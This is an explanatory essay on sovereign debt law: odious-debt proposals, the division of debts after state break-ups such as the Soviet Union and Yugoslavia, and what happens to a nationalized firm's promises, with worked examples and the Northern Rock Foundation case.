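Megliani proposes that national legislatures limit repayment to the part of an odious loan that benefited the population. He notes that Sack accepted that a loan could be odious in whole or in part. If a statute made odious loans illegal, English and American courts might refuse to order the return of any of the money. Britain and the United States, whose laws govern most of these loans, would then be reluctant to pass such a statute, and Megliani hopes that allowing partial repayment would persuade them. His model is a British act of 2010 that caps what creditors can recover in British courts from the poorest indebted countries. Parliament passed it after the High Court in London ordered Zambia to pay one creditor $15.4 million.

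It is hard to work out whether a loan benefited anyone, because once it enters the general budget, nobody can say which spending it paid for. Megliani suggests counting schools and roads as beneficial and political prisons as generally not. For neutral items a dictatorship bought, such as government offices, he would compare the price with the current market value and treat any shortfall in value as money that did no good. These rules would help, but because money is interchangeable, a loan for a hospital frees the dictator's own revenue to pay the secret police.

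Buchheit and colleagues prefer defences that already exist in domestic law. A ruler who signs a loan acts as an agent for the state, which is the principal. A lender who knows that an agent is borrowing for himself generally cannot make the principal pay. A court may also turn away a claimant who behaved improperly in the same deal, or refuse to enforce a contract that offends public policy. None of these defences requires a judge to decide whether a regime was despotic. Mozambique's Constitutional Council used domestic law in a similar way in 2019 and 2020, when it declared three state-backed loans invalid because the government had bypassed parliament.

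The main problem with this approach is again proof, because the new government still has to show what the lender knew. A judge may also decide that the state was equally at fault, since its own leader took part, and a foreign court need not follow a ruling like Mozambique's. Buchheit and colleagues claim only that such defences would deal with many cases.

The economists Michael Kremer and Seema Jayachandran propose warning lenders in advance. An official body would declare a regime odious, and later governments could then refuse to repay anything it borrowed after the declaration. As Oosterlinck and colleagues explain the idea, these governments would face no legal penalty or damage to their reputation, provided that they honoured the older debts. Lenders would know which loans might not be repaid, and the dictator would struggle to borrow. Declaring debts odious after the money has been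 lent creates more uncertainty, because every new government has a motive to say that its predecessor's debts qualify.

But somebody would have to decide which regimes to name, and powerful countries would want to protect their allies. Much of the world accepted apartheid South Africa for years. Even Tinoco, the usual example of a despot in this literature, was fairly popular at first. The proposal would also not help countries that already owe a dictator's debts.

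### A loan of 100

Suppose a dictator borrows 100, spends 60 on a port and steals 40, and the lender knew about the theft from the start. The dictator falls from power before repaying anything. Leaving interest aside, the approaches lead to very different answers.

| Approach | Amount still owing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity rule with no exception | 100 | The state was the borrower. |
| Sack's test, applied to the loan as a whole | Probably 100 | The port served the country, so the loan as a whole does not meet the second condition. |
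| Sack's test, applied to each part | 60 | Only the stolen part is odious. |
| Repayment of what benefited the population | 60 or less | The answer depends on the value of the port. |
| Agency defence | Probably 60 | The dictator had no authority to borrow 40 for himself, and the lender knew it. |
| A court finds the whole contract illegal | Between 0 and 60 | The court may or may not order the state to pay for the benefit it received. |
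| Regime declared odious in advance | 0 or 100 | The new government owes nothing if the loan came after the declaration, and everything if it came before. |

If a court treated the port as a neutral asset and the port would now sell for only 45, Megliani's method would leave 45 owing. If the lender had not known about the theft, Sack's test, the equitable rule and the agency defence would all probably leave the full 100 owing. Real cases are seldom this clear. Buchheit and colleagues imagine a $50 million loan for a children's hospital from which the dictator takes a 5 per cent commission, perhaps just small enough for the lender to overlook.

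The approaches also differ in how strongly they discourage the loan. Suppose a lender considering a loan of 100 sees a one-in-four chance that the dictator will fall before he repays. If it would recover 60 after his fall, it breaks even by charging about 113, because three-quarters of 113 plus a quarter of 60 is roughly 100. If it would recover nothing, it has to charge about 133. Partial repayment is fairer to a lender that financed a real port, but it adds much less to the price of lending to a thief. If the dictator survives, the country pays the higher price.

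### A promise to give wealth away

A new government might try to apply the same reasoning to a promise to give wealth away, such as an AI sharing pledge. Its citizens received nothing for the promise and may object that they never agreed to it, and the recipients would know both things. In that respect, a gift fits Sack's conditions better than most loans. If the state owed only as much as its own population had gained, it might owe nothing.

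However, Sack aimed his exception at lenders who knowingly financed harm, and the recipients of a gift did not finance anything. Spending that does not benefit a country's own people is not necessarily hostile to them. If it were, foreign aid would be odious. The objection about consent is stronger when a dictator made the promise. If an elected government made it with the legislature's approval, the citizens consented in the same indirect way they consent to public borrowing.

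Haiti's debt to France is a partial parallel. In 1825, with French warships off its coast, Haiti promised France 150 million francs, largely to compensate colonists who had lost their property when Haiti won its independence. Oosterlinck and colleagues class this among the debts that one might call odious but the debtor paid anyway. However, it looks odious mostly because France threatened force, and a voluntary pledge would not have that defect.

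A government that wanted to abandon such a pledge would probably not need to call it odious. The practical reasons for honouring a predecessor's loans hardly apply to gifts, and the government would have simpler arguments under the rules on one-sided promises.

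## Dividing debts, assets and treaties when a state breaks up

The continuity rule settles less after a break-up than after a coup or a revolution. If one part of the old state is its continuator, that part still owes the old debts, but the other parts have taken some of the taxpayers and perhaps whatever the money bought. If there is no continuator, the state that borrowed the money no longer exists.

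Lawyers have argued for centuries about what the new states then owe. Paulus (2008), in *The Evolution of the "Concept of Odious Debts"*, finds that lawyers trained in the civil law of continental Europe tend to think a successor must take on its predecessor's debts, while those trained in English-style common law are warier or reject the idea. Megliani describes one old theory in which the new state inherits debts as an heir does, and another in which a sovereign's debts are personal and do not pass on. No theory has won wide support, so states have mostly had to bargain.

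### The 1983 convention

The closest thing to a code is the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives and Debts, printed in the United Nations (1983) *Juridical Yearbook*. It leaves states largely free to agree on their own division, and most of its rules apply only if they fail to agree.

| What has happened | The old state's debts | The old state's property |
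|---|---|---|
| Part of the territory moves to another existing state | An equitable proportion passes | Land and buildings in the territory pass, with movable property used in running it |
| A region secedes | An equitable proportion passes | The same, plus an equitable proportion of other movable property |
| The state dissolves | The successors take equitable proportions | The same as for secession, plus equitable proportions of land and buildings abroad |
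| States merge | All pass | All passes |
| A colony becomes independent | None pass | Land and buildings in the territory pass, with a share of other property the colony helped to create |

The convention gives no formula for an equitable proportion, but negotiators are supposed to consider in particular the property that passes with a debt. A successor that keeps a power station should therefore expect to take on much of the loan that paid for it. Each successor also receives the archives it needs to run its territory, and the other states must give it their best evidence of its borders.

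A colony usually had little say in what the colonial power borrowed, and the convention frees it from those debts unless it agrees to take some on. Even then, the debt must be linked to property the new state receives, and paying it must not endanger the basic balance of its economy. Earlier colonies did not always get these terms. Megliani recounts that Indonesia, negotiating its independence from the Netherlands in 1949, at first refused to pay for Dutch military operations against its independence movement, but eventually accepted part of the debt.

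Governments adopted the convention by 54 votes to 11, with 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations (1983) record. The opponents included the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Switzerland, where many large lenders were based. The convention needs 15 parties to come into force. It had seven in March 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's database entry, *1983 Vienna Convention on the Succession of States*. The United Nations' official list, *Convention de Vienne sur la succession d'États en matière de biens*, shows that six of them were once part of the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia and the seventh is Liberia. Even if it came into force, the convention would normally cover only later successions.

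Aust concludes in *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* that the convention neither fully reflected existing custom nor made new law that most states could accept. He also finds it too vague to apply, because negotiators who must divide things equitably still do not know who should get what. Aust was for many years a legal adviser to the British government, which voted against the convention, but the convention's wording supports his claim that it is too vague.

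The convention defines a state debt as one owed to another state, an international organization or another subject of international law, so it leaves out bonds held by private investors and loans from commercial banks.

The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, has tried to fill these gaps with its 2001 resolution, *State Succession in Matters of Property and Debts*, which also covers private creditors. Under the resolution, property and debts should pass together. Whatever belongs to a particular territory goes with it, and the states divide the rest using criteria such as their shares of national output. The division should leave every state able to survive. If talks fail, any of the states may ask a court or arbitrators to fix the shares. The resolution is not binding, and parts of it are explicitly proposals for what the law should become.

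A creditor can argue with some confidence that the successor states must negotiate in good faith and that the division of the debt should be equitable. Each state's exact share has to come from an agreement or, occasionally, from a tribunal that the states have accepted.

### National, local and project debts

Negotiators first have to work out which debts belonged to the old state. The International Law Commission (1981), which drafted the convention, discussed the distinctions in its commentary:

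- A *national debt* is one that the central government took on for the country as a whole, such as a loan to cover its budget deficit. The successors divide it.
- A *local debt* is one that a city, province or local utility took on in its own name. It was never the state's debt, so the successors have nothing to divide, and the city goes on owing it.
- A *localized debt* is one that the central government took on for a project in one region, such as a dam. The successors have to divide it, but the one that keeps the dam should normally bear more of it.

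Local debts can be hard to tell from localized ones. The commission suggested looking at who the debtor was, how much financial independence the region had, where the money was meant to be spent and whether the lender held security there. It considered the debtor's identity the least uncertain guide. A separate regional budget is weaker evidence, because a colonial power could charge a colony's budget for settling colonists there or, as Spain did in Cuba, for suppressing the colony's independence movement. The commission regarded loans for these purposes as the colonial power's own debts, whatever budget they appeared in.

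The commission suggested three tests for whether charging a region for a localized debt is justified: whether the government intended to spend the money there, whether it did so, and whether the region benefited. A loan for a military base might pass the first two tests but not the third.

The Institute adds that the new state is not liable for local debts unless the old state was or the new state accepts liability. A bank that lent to a provincial city therefore cannot assume that the new state's treasury will repay the loan.

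### Dividing a debt of 100

Suppose a state dissolves into three successors, Coast, Plains and Hills, and leaves a debt of 100. The old government had spent 30 on a port in Coast, 10 on a road in Plains and 60 on a dam in Hills. Coast has 25 per cent of the people and 50 per cent of the output. Plains has 50 per cent of the people and 35 per cent of the output. Hills has 25 per cent of the people and 15 per cent of the output.

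| Successor | Owes, by population | Owes, by output | Owes, by location of the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Plains | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Hills | 25 | 15 | 60 |

Coast pays least if they divide the debt by population, Plains if they divide it by location, and Hills if they divide it by output. A majority vote would not settle the matter either, because whichever method they chose, two of the three would prefer another. Plains and Hills prefer output to population, Coast and Plains prefer location to output, and Coast and Hills prefer population to location.

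The comparison changes if it includes the assets each successor keeps. If the port, road and dam are still worth what they cost, dividing the debt by location leaves all three successors even. Dividing it by population leaves Hills 35 ahead, because it owes 25 and keeps a dam worth 60. Coast is 5 ahead and Plains is 40 behind. Dividing it by output leaves Hills 45 ahead, Coast 20 behind and Plains 25 behind.

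Dividing the debt by location therefore looks fairest, provided that the assets have kept their value. If a war has destroyed the dam, Hills owes 60 for a dam it cannot use. Even if the dam works, Hills may be unable to pay. If the three states together produce 200 a year, Hills produces 30, half of what it owes. A lender might prefer a key that put more of the debt on Coast. Averaging the three keys would give Coast 35, Plains about 32 and Hills about 33.

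The kind of debt also matters. If an electricity company in Hills had borrowed the 60 in its own name, the company would still owe it, and the successors would divide only the other 40. If they divided it by output, Coast would owe 20, Plains 14 and Hills 6.

A lender can avoid this argument if it persuades the successors to accept *joint and several liability*. It may then collect the full 100 from any one of them, and whoever pays has to recover the others' shares. Coast would take a considerable risk by agreeing, since the lender would probably turn to it first.

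### The Soviet Union

In the autumn of 1991, the Soviet Union was short of foreign currency and its republics were leaving. Its foreign debt was more than $66 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Settle Soviet Debt in 2017* (2017), though other press figures range from $60 billion to $80 billion.

Western creditors wanted the republics to accept joint and several liability. They had lent to one government that controlled the country's oil, gas and gold, and now they might have a dozen or more debtors, most of them without reserves or a credit record. If each republic was liable for the whole debt, creditors could seek payment from Russia, which had most of the exports, and leave the republics to settle their shares among themselves. International law did not clearly entitle creditors to this arrangement. The Institute's later resolution rejects joint and several liability as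 a general rule, so creditors need the successors' consent.

In November 1991, eight of the 12 remaining Soviet republics signed an agreement taking responsibility for the Soviet debt. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Uzbekistan did not sign. They objected to joint responsibility or to paying more than a fair share.

In December the republics negotiated a treaty that fixed their shares of the debt and the assets abroad. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, Russia's share was 61.34 per cent and Ukraine's 16.37 per cent. The formula combined population with measures of income and foreign trade. Ukraine's share of the $66 billion debt was about $10.8 billion. A Ukrainian official promised to begin payments on 1 January 1992, with $2.5 billion due that year, according to American Banker's *Ukraine set to repay share of Soviet debt*.

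Ukraine was willing to take on its own share of the Soviet debt but not to guarantee the other republics' shares, which could have left it liable for the whole debt. It resisted joint responsibility for three months, complaining that the arrangement perpetuated the Soviet Union under Russian leadership. It gave way in March 1992, after Western bankers had repeatedly warned of a credit blockade. "We were obliged to reckon with the creditors' opinion," said Prime Minister Vitold Fokin (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

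Most of the republics could not pay in any case. Russia offered them a *zero option*, under which it would take over each republic's share of the debt and of the foreign assets. These assets included embassies, bank balances and loans to Soviet allies, many of which were unlikely to repay in full. A share of the assets was hard to value, but the republics knew that the debt payments were due. By the mid-1990s all the republics except Georgia and the three Baltic states had agreed, according to The Moscow Times (2017). The Baltic states did not consider themselves successors to the Soviet Union because they held that it had occupied them illegally since 1940.

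Ukraine insisted on its share of the property abroad, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine, Russia Near Debt Deal*. In December 1994, its new prime minister, Vitaly Masol, signed the zero option, saying that Ukraine did not have the $800 million a year it needed to service the debt, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, Ukraine Reach Zero Option Deal*. But the Ukrainian parliament never ratified the agreement, and the dispute was growing again by 2022. The scholar Aleksey Uvarov, cited by the blog Window on Eurasia (2022), thinks Ukraine may now have a better chance in foreign courts because some Western governments support confiscating Russian assets to pay for war damage. The politics have changed more than the merits of the claim. If Ukraine claims 16.37 per cent of the assets, Russia can reply that it has also paid Ukraine's 16.37 per cent of the debt. Without an agreed inventory,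 it is hard to say which would owe the other.

Russia also wanted to be the continuator of the Soviet Union. In December 1991, other former republics supported its taking over the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council, and foreign governments generally agreed. Being the continuator strengthened Russia's claim to Soviet buildings abroad, since the 1983 convention divides such buildings when a state dissolves but does not require a surviving state to share them with a region that secedes. Russia took on the other republics' shares of the debt because it had agreed to, not because its status required it, since a seceding region also owes an equitable proportion.

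The creditors now had a single debtor, but they were not paid promptly. The World Bank's *Agreement with the Government of the Russian Federation* (1996) records that 18 creditor governments met with Russia alone in April 1996 to consider easing its debt payments, including those on Soviet loans. In 2000 foreign banks agreed to write off more than a third of the Soviet debt they held. After oil prices rose, Russia paid off its remaining Soviet debt to the Paris Club early, in August 2006, partly to improve its standing as a borrower.

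The last payment to a foreign state was $125.2 million to Bosnia and Herzegovina on 8 August 2017. The Soviet Union had not paid for all the consumer goods it bought from Yugoslavia. After Yugoslavia also broke up, its successors divided the claim.

### Yugoslavia

Serbia and Montenegro wanted the position Russia had obtained. In April 1992 they formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and claimed that it was the old Yugoslavia without four of its republics. If other states had accepted this, the new federation could have kept the United Nations seat and had a much stronger claim to the old state's embassies and foreign reserves. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia would have had to ask it for a share.

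The European Community's peace conference had set up a five-member arbitration commission to advise on such questions. Most people call it the Badinter Commission, after its chairman, the French jurist Robert Badinter. In November 1991 it advised that Yugoslavia was in the process of dissolving. Some lawyers considered this premature, because parts of the federal government still functioned and not every republic had fully committed to independence.

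By July 1992, the Yugoslav Arbitration Commission had found in *Opinion No. 8* (1992) that the dissolution was complete. *Opinion No. 10* (1992) concluded that the Federal Republic was a new state and could not be the sole successor, relying partly on a Security Council resolution which noted that other states had not generally accepted its claim to the old United Nations seat. Under *Opinion No. 9* (1992), the successors had to agree on an equitable division.

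Size does not fully explain why Russia's claim to continue the Soviet Union was accepted and the Federal Republic's claim to continue Yugoslavia was not. Russia had about half the Soviet population, and Serbia and Montenegro, which made up the Federal Republic, had somewhat under half of Yugoslavia's. But most of the other Soviet republics supported Russia's claim, while the other four Yugoslav successors opposed the Federal Republic's. The other successors' positions therefore help predict whether a state will count as a continuator.

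The commission's opinions were only advisory. In *Opinion No. 12* (1993), the commission returned to the problem of successors that refused to co-operate and considered whether other states could take countermeasures against them.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had more practical influence, because the successors wanted to borrow from it. In December 1992 it decided that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and assigned each successor a percentage of the country's assets and liabilities at the fund. A successor had to accept its percentage before it could inherit membership. The Federal Republic did so in December 2000, two months after its president, Slobodan Milošević, fell from power.

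Until then, the wider negotiations had made little progress. Aust attributes this largely to the Federal Republic's insistence that it was the old state. State property was also hard to define. The 1983 convention defines it as whatever the old state owned under its own law, but Yugoslav law placed property in "social ownership", meaning that it belonged to society as a whole. Degan (1996), in *Disagreements over the Definition of State Property*, described the property to be divided as still one of the most controversial issues. The republics had also become independent on different dates, and a bank balance could change a good deal between those dates.

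Yugoslavia's five successor states signed an Agreement on Succession Issues in Vienna on 29 June 2001, and it came into force in June 2004. It divided Yugoslavia's financial assets abroad in proportions close to those the IMF had used.

| Successor | IMF key, 1992 (per cent) | Financial assets abroad, 2001 agreement (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 36.52 | 38.0 |
| Croatia | 28.49 | 23.0 |
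| Slovenia | 16.39 | 16.0 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20 | 15.5 |
| Macedonia | 5.40 | 7.5 |

Aust says the negotiators relied mainly on "old-fashioned horse-trading" and got little help from the idea of equity. The table is consistent with that, since Croatia received much less than the IMF's key would have given it and no obvious formula produces the new figures. But Bosnia and Macedonia, the poorest of the five, both gained, so the result was not arbitrary.

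Each successor generally took on the foreign loans whose final user, such as a factory or a power company, was in its own territory, and the successors negotiated over the rest. They did not apply a single percentage to the whole foreign debt. This approach treated many loans roughly as the International Law Commission would have treated localized debts.

Czechoslovakia was much easier to divide because its two successors got along reasonably well. They agreed on a ratio of roughly two to one, which Aust notes was close to that of their populations.

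### The savers' deposits

The Vienna agreement did not settle what would happen to household savings, although *State Succession to Assets and Debts* (Shaw, 2001) described it as a final resolution of the outstanding questions. Before the break-up, Yugoslav banks offered high interest on foreign-currency deposits, which the federation guaranteed. The banks passed much of the currency to the national bank in Belgrade. When the economy collapsed, most savers could not withdraw their money.

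After 1992, a family in Sarajevo that had deposited money at the local branch of a Slovenian bank had a claim against a foreign bank and a guarantee from a state that no longer existed. Slovenia treated the guarantee as a debt for all the successor states to share. The Vienna agreement only required them to negotiate about it, and the talks soon failed.

Emina Ališić and two other savers took all five of Yugoslavia's successor states to the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2014 its Grand Chamber held that Slovenia was responsible for deposits at the Sarajevo branch of Ljubljanska Banka, and Serbia for deposits at the Tuzla branch of Investbanka. Both branches were in Bosnia, so dividing the debts by territory would have made Bosnia liable. The judges reasoned that the banks had owed the money throughout, and that Slovenia and Serbia were responsible for banks they controlled and had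 left unable to pay. They ordered both states to arrange repayment and held that the unfinished negotiations did not justify making savers wait more than twenty years.

The judgment helps creditors who can show that a particular bank or company still owes them money and that a particular state controls it. It is much less useful to creditors who have only a general claim on the state that broke up. The savers could also take their case to a court whose authority all five governments had accepted, an option most foreign lenders don't have.

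### Treaties and the Lisbon Protocol

States can divide a debt by percentage, but most treaty duties are harder to divide. The *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) has been in force since November 1996, though few states have joined it. Under its rules, a former colony starts with a "clean slate" and may choose which of the colonial power's treaties to join. When a state breaks up outside decolonization, treaties that covered its whole territory normally continue to bind each part. Borders fixed by treaty remain in place after a succession, even for a former colony.

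Many lawyers doubt that the rule for other break-ups reflects customary law. In *Treaty Succession and Related Issues*, an American State Department lawyer said in March 1992 that the law on the subject was unsettled and that there might not be any. The lawyer expected the Soviet case to shape whatever law emerged. Some states have chosen to follow the 1978 rules anyway. The Czech Republic declared that it would apply them to its own creation in its dealings with states that accepted the declaration, according to the page *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

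The United States did not want the reduction of nuclear weapons to depend on unsettled law. It had signed the START treaty with the Soviet Union in July 1991 to reduce both countries' long-range nuclear forces, but the treaty was not yet in force when the Soviet Union dissolved. Soviet long-range weapons were left in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Russia was the Soviet Union's continuator, but it could not by itself promise inspections or the destruction of missile silos in the other three countries.

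In May 1992, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made the four Soviet successors parties to START. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, so only Russia kept the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear power. Ukraine's parliament at first attached conditions, but Ukraine joined the non-proliferation treaty in December 1994, after Russia, Britain and the United States gave it security assurances. START came into force the same day. By the end of 1996, all three countries had sent their remaining Soviet warheads to Russia.

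## What happens to a firm's promises when the state takes it over

The outcome of the Yugoslav savers' case depended partly on which states controlled their banks. When a state takes over a firm, anyone to whom the firm has made a promise needs to know whether the firm must still keep it, and whether the state must pay if the firm does not. The answers depend largely on how the state takes control.

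### Four forms of takeover

When a state buys or seizes a firm's shares, the company remains the same legal person, so it keeps its contracts and debts, much as a state keeps its obligations when its government changes. Britain took over the mortgage bank Northern Rock in this way in February 2008. Many commercial contracts let the other side cancel or demand early repayment if a company changes owners, and a rush of such demands could have damaged the bank further. Article 12 of *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* (2008), the regulation under which the Treasury took the shares, therefore barred anyone from treating the transfer as a default or as grounds for ending a contract.

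A state can instead take a firm's assets without taking over the company. The debts normally stay with the company, which may be left unable to pay them. In 2002 the Canadian firm Crystallex obtained the right to mine the Las Cristinas gold deposits in Venezuela for 20 years. Venezuela seized the works in 2011 without compensation and gave the mining rights to its state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), for nothing. Crystallex still owed its own lenders, and that December it sought protection from them in a Canadian court. If it had promised a charity a share of its gold revenue, the charity would have had a claim on Crystallex and probably none on PDVSA, which had the gold. A creditor with a mortgage on the mine might have done better, unless the law authorizing the seizure cancelled such rights.

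When an administrator takes temporary control of a firm, the shareholders keep their shares but lose their say in how it is run. In September 2008 the US government put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy home loans from American lenders, into *conservatorship*. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took over the powers of their directors and shareholders. The companies still owed their debts, but the law let FHFA cancel contracts that it considered burdensome, and the other party could then claim only its direct losses. Although this control was meant to be temporary, both firms were still in conservatorship 16 years later.

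Finally, a state can leave the owners and managers in place and direct what the firm produces. In March 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order General Motors to accept federal contracts for ventilators and give them priority. A firm under such an order still owes everything it owed before, but the act shields it from damages if obeying the order makes it break another contract. Someone entitled to a share of the firm's profit keeps that claim, but the profit may shrink if the state takes up the factory's capacity or sets a low price.

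### Why the state does not automatically owe a nationalized firm's debts

American courts presume that a state is not liable for the obligations of a firm it owns, though creditors often assume that it is. The presumption comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *First National City Bank v. Banco Para el Comercio Exterior de Cuba* (1983), known as *Bancec* after the Cuban bank in the case.

Cuba's revolutionary government set up Bancec in 1960 to handle foreign trade, with Che Guevara as its president. Bancec sold sugar, and the American bank now called Citibank issued a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller. Bancec asked for its $193,280 in September. Within days Cuba seized Citibank's Cuban branches, and Citibank kept the money as partial compensation for them. Bancec sued, arguing that it was a separate company and had not seized anything.

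The court agreed that judges should normally treat a state-owned company as separate from the state. Otherwise, anyone lending to such a company would have to worry about every claim against its government, and the company would find it harder to borrow. But the court recognized exceptions when the state controls the company so extensively that the company is merely its agent, and when treating the two as separate would "work fraud or injustice". It declined to set a mechanical formula for either exception.

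Citibank won because a ruling against it would have been unjust. Cuba had dissolved Bancec soon after the suit began, so any money recovered would have gone to the Cuban government or its central bank. Neither could have sued in an American court without facing Citibank's claim for the branches.

In *Bancec*, a creditor used a state's debt to reduce what it owed a state-owned firm. Someone relying on a nationalized firm's promise usually needs instead to make the state pay what the firm owes. The same presumption applies, that the state and the firm are legally separate. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let container-leasing companies sue Venezuela over the conduct of a state-owned shipping line, because the government had behaved much like any other majority shareholder.

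Crystallex's case shows how much evidence it takes to overcome the presumption. The company won a $1.2 billion arbitration award for the mine but could not find any commercial property in the United States that belonged to Venezuela itself and that it could lawfully seize. It then sought PDVSA's shares in the American holding company above the oil refiner Citgo. In *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit considered who controlled PDVSA's finances and daily business, who received its profits and who benefited from its conduct. The court also considered whether treating PDVSA as separate would let Venezuela use American courts while avoiding its obligations.

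The evidence of state control was unusually strong. President Hugo Chávez had fired about 40 per cent of PDVSA's workforce in 2002 for protesting against government control. The company's presidents had generally been senior cabinet members since then, and the government made it supply Venezuela's allies with oil below the market price. PDVSA argued that it had played no part in Crystallex's injury, but the court held that sufficiently extensive control was enough by itself. Justia's *OI European Group BV v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2023) shows that other creditors have since used the same exception.

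The ruling let Venezuela's creditors compete with PDVSA's own lenders for the company's assets. The court reasoned that the lenders had known Venezuela controlled the company. Some of them had also taken a 50.1 per cent interest in Citgo's parent company as security, which the ruling did not affect. People with unsecured claims against a nationalized firm may therefore be unable to collect from the state and may also have to compete with the state's creditors for the firm's assets.

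*Bancec* deals with foreign governments in American courts. In a firm's home country, the legislature can decide by statute which promises survive a takeover, as Britain did with Northern Rock.

### The Northern Rock Foundation

Northern Rock was a building society, a lender owned by its savers and borrowers, until it became a bank with ordinary shareholders in 1997. The conversion created a charity, the Northern Rock Foundation, mainly to help disadvantaged people in north-east England and Cumbria. The bank covenanted to pay the Foundation 5 per cent of each year's pre-tax profit, according to *Northern Rock Foundation History and Achievements* (Robinson, 2015), a review that the Foundation commissioned.

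The directors thought another bank might buy Northern Rock one day, so they also gave the Foundation special shares. These carried no votes or dividends, according to 3BL Media (2007), but would convert into 15 per cent of the bank's ordinary shares if its ownership changed. The Foundation would then have an endowment to support it.

The Foundation received £9.9 million under the covenant in 1998 and £31.3 million in 2006, which it spent on carers' groups, former coalfield towns, prison training, theatres and other causes. In mid-2007 its trustees were considering larger offices and believed that a takeover of the bank might bring an endowment of £1 billion. The bank collapsed that September, when it could no longer borrow in the money markets.

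The Treasury's order of February 2008 removed both protections. It transferred all the bank's shares, including the Foundation's, to the Treasury's nominee. It then converted the Foundation's special shares into ordinary ones, as a private takeover would have done, and terminated the covenant. By then the shares belonged to the state, so the Foundation got no endowment. Its only claim was to the compensation due to former shareholders, and the official valuation valued the shares at zero. The same order kept the bank's other contracts running.

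The government agreed to a replacement for the Foundation's 5 per cent share of profits. Northern Rock (2009) reported that it had paid the Foundation £15 million in 2008 and would pay the same in 2009 and 2010. This was less than half the 2006 payment, but a share of profits would have paid nothing while the bank was losing money.

In January 2010 the government split the bank in two. A new retail bank took the branches and savings accounts, while an asset-management company kept most of the old mortgages. After the fixed payments ended, the Foundation was entitled to 1 per cent of pre-tax profit until the retail bank's sale, according to Bdaily's *Northern Rock Foundation to be wound up* (2014). But the retail bank was making losses, while the old mortgages earned money. The Foundation's income from all sources in 2011 was £339,000.

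Virgin Money agreed to buy Northern Rock's retail bank for £747 million in cash. It committed to extend support for the Northern Rock Foundation "for a further year", according to the UK Government's *Chancellor announces sale of Northern Rock plc*. Virgin Money had given £1.5 million by the time the trustees announced in April 2014 that the Foundation would close. It then offered £1 million a year for five years if the Foundation could raise £3 million a year from other businesses in the region. The trustees did not think they could raise that much, as Civil Society's *Northern Rock Foundation says closure is now likely* reported.

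The Foundation kept making grants from its reserves. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE NORTHERN ROCK FOUNDATION* lists spending of at least £8 million in every accounting period from 2011 to April 2016, although income never rose above £1.3 million. The Foundation left the charity register in March 2017. Virgin Money set up its own foundation, to which the government promised £1 million a year for four years. The new foundation's income was £1.83 million in the year to September 2023, about 6 per cent of what the covenant had paid in 2006.

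### What the Foundation's beneficiaries lost

The Foundation received £45 million in replacement payments, about £49 million less than the £93.9 million it would have received from three more years at the level of 2006, the best year. Part of that gap reflects a fall in profit that had begun before the takeover. A fairer estimate applies the 5 per cent to what the business actually earned under state ownership, using approximate figures from the National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012).

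| Period | Pre-tax result | Due under the covenant | Paid by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Loss of £1.4 billion | Nothing | £15 million |
| 2009 | Loss of £0.3 billion | Nothing | £15 million |
| 2010 and 2011 | Profit of about £1 billion | About £50 million | About £15 million |
| Total | | About £50 million | About £45 million |

On these figures, the Foundation lost only about £5 million in the first four years. It might have lost nothing, because the £1 billion seems to have come from the old mortgages alone, and if the covenant covered both companies, the retail bank's losses would have reduced the sum due. The timing also helped, because the Foundation received most of its money in years when the covenant would have paid nothing.

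The Foundation lost more later, because it had no claim on anything the old mortgages earned after 2011. Under the covenant, it would have received £5 million for every £100 million of profit. It also lost its stake in the bank. Fifteen per cent of the £747 million Virgin Money paid would have been about £112 million, but that overstates the loss, because the Treasury had put about £1.4 billion of new capital into the retail bank and would have expected a correspondingly larger share.

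The Treasury could fairly reply that the bank made its later profits only because taxpayers had rescued it. If Northern Rock had gone into an ordinary insolvency, its lenders would have been paid first and the Foundation would probably have received very little. This is a good argument for suspending the covenant until the bank had repaid its public support, but a weaker one for ending it permanently.

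### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the housing funds

In July 2008, weeks before the conservatorships began, Congress required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to contribute to two new federal funds. The Housing Trust Fund would mainly pay for rental homes for people with extremely low incomes, and the Capital Magnet Fund would make grants to community lenders and housing organizations. The firms had to set aside 4.2 *basis points* of their new business, or 42 cents for every $1,000 of home loans they bought. Unlike Northern Rock's covenant, this formula required payment even in years when the firms lost money.

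Congress allowed FHFA's director to suspend the payments temporarily if they would add to the firm's financial instability, leave it short of capital, or prevent it from completing a plan to rebuild its capital (FHFA 2014, letter to Fannie Mae). The director suspended them on 13 November 2008, before either firm had paid anything (Zagorski 2014, *FHFA Directs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to Begin Making Contributions*).

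Few people could have objected to the suspension at the time, because both firms were making enormous losses and the Treasury was covering them. The firms returned to profit in 2012, and by 2014 they had paid the Treasury more than the roughly $187 billion it had put in, but the suspension continued. According to the investor blog ValuePlays, housing groups sued in July 2013, and an FHFA spokesperson responded that the firms' future was still uncertain.

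In early 2014, 33 senators asked for the payments to start. Vote Smart's *Letter to Mel Watt, Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2014) objected that this would put taxpayers at further risk while the firms could still draw on the Treasury. Both sides had a point, because the firms had plenty of income but had to give almost all of it to the Treasury under the rescue terms, so they could not build up much capital. While those terms lasted, a cautious director could keep finding the firms too weak to pay.

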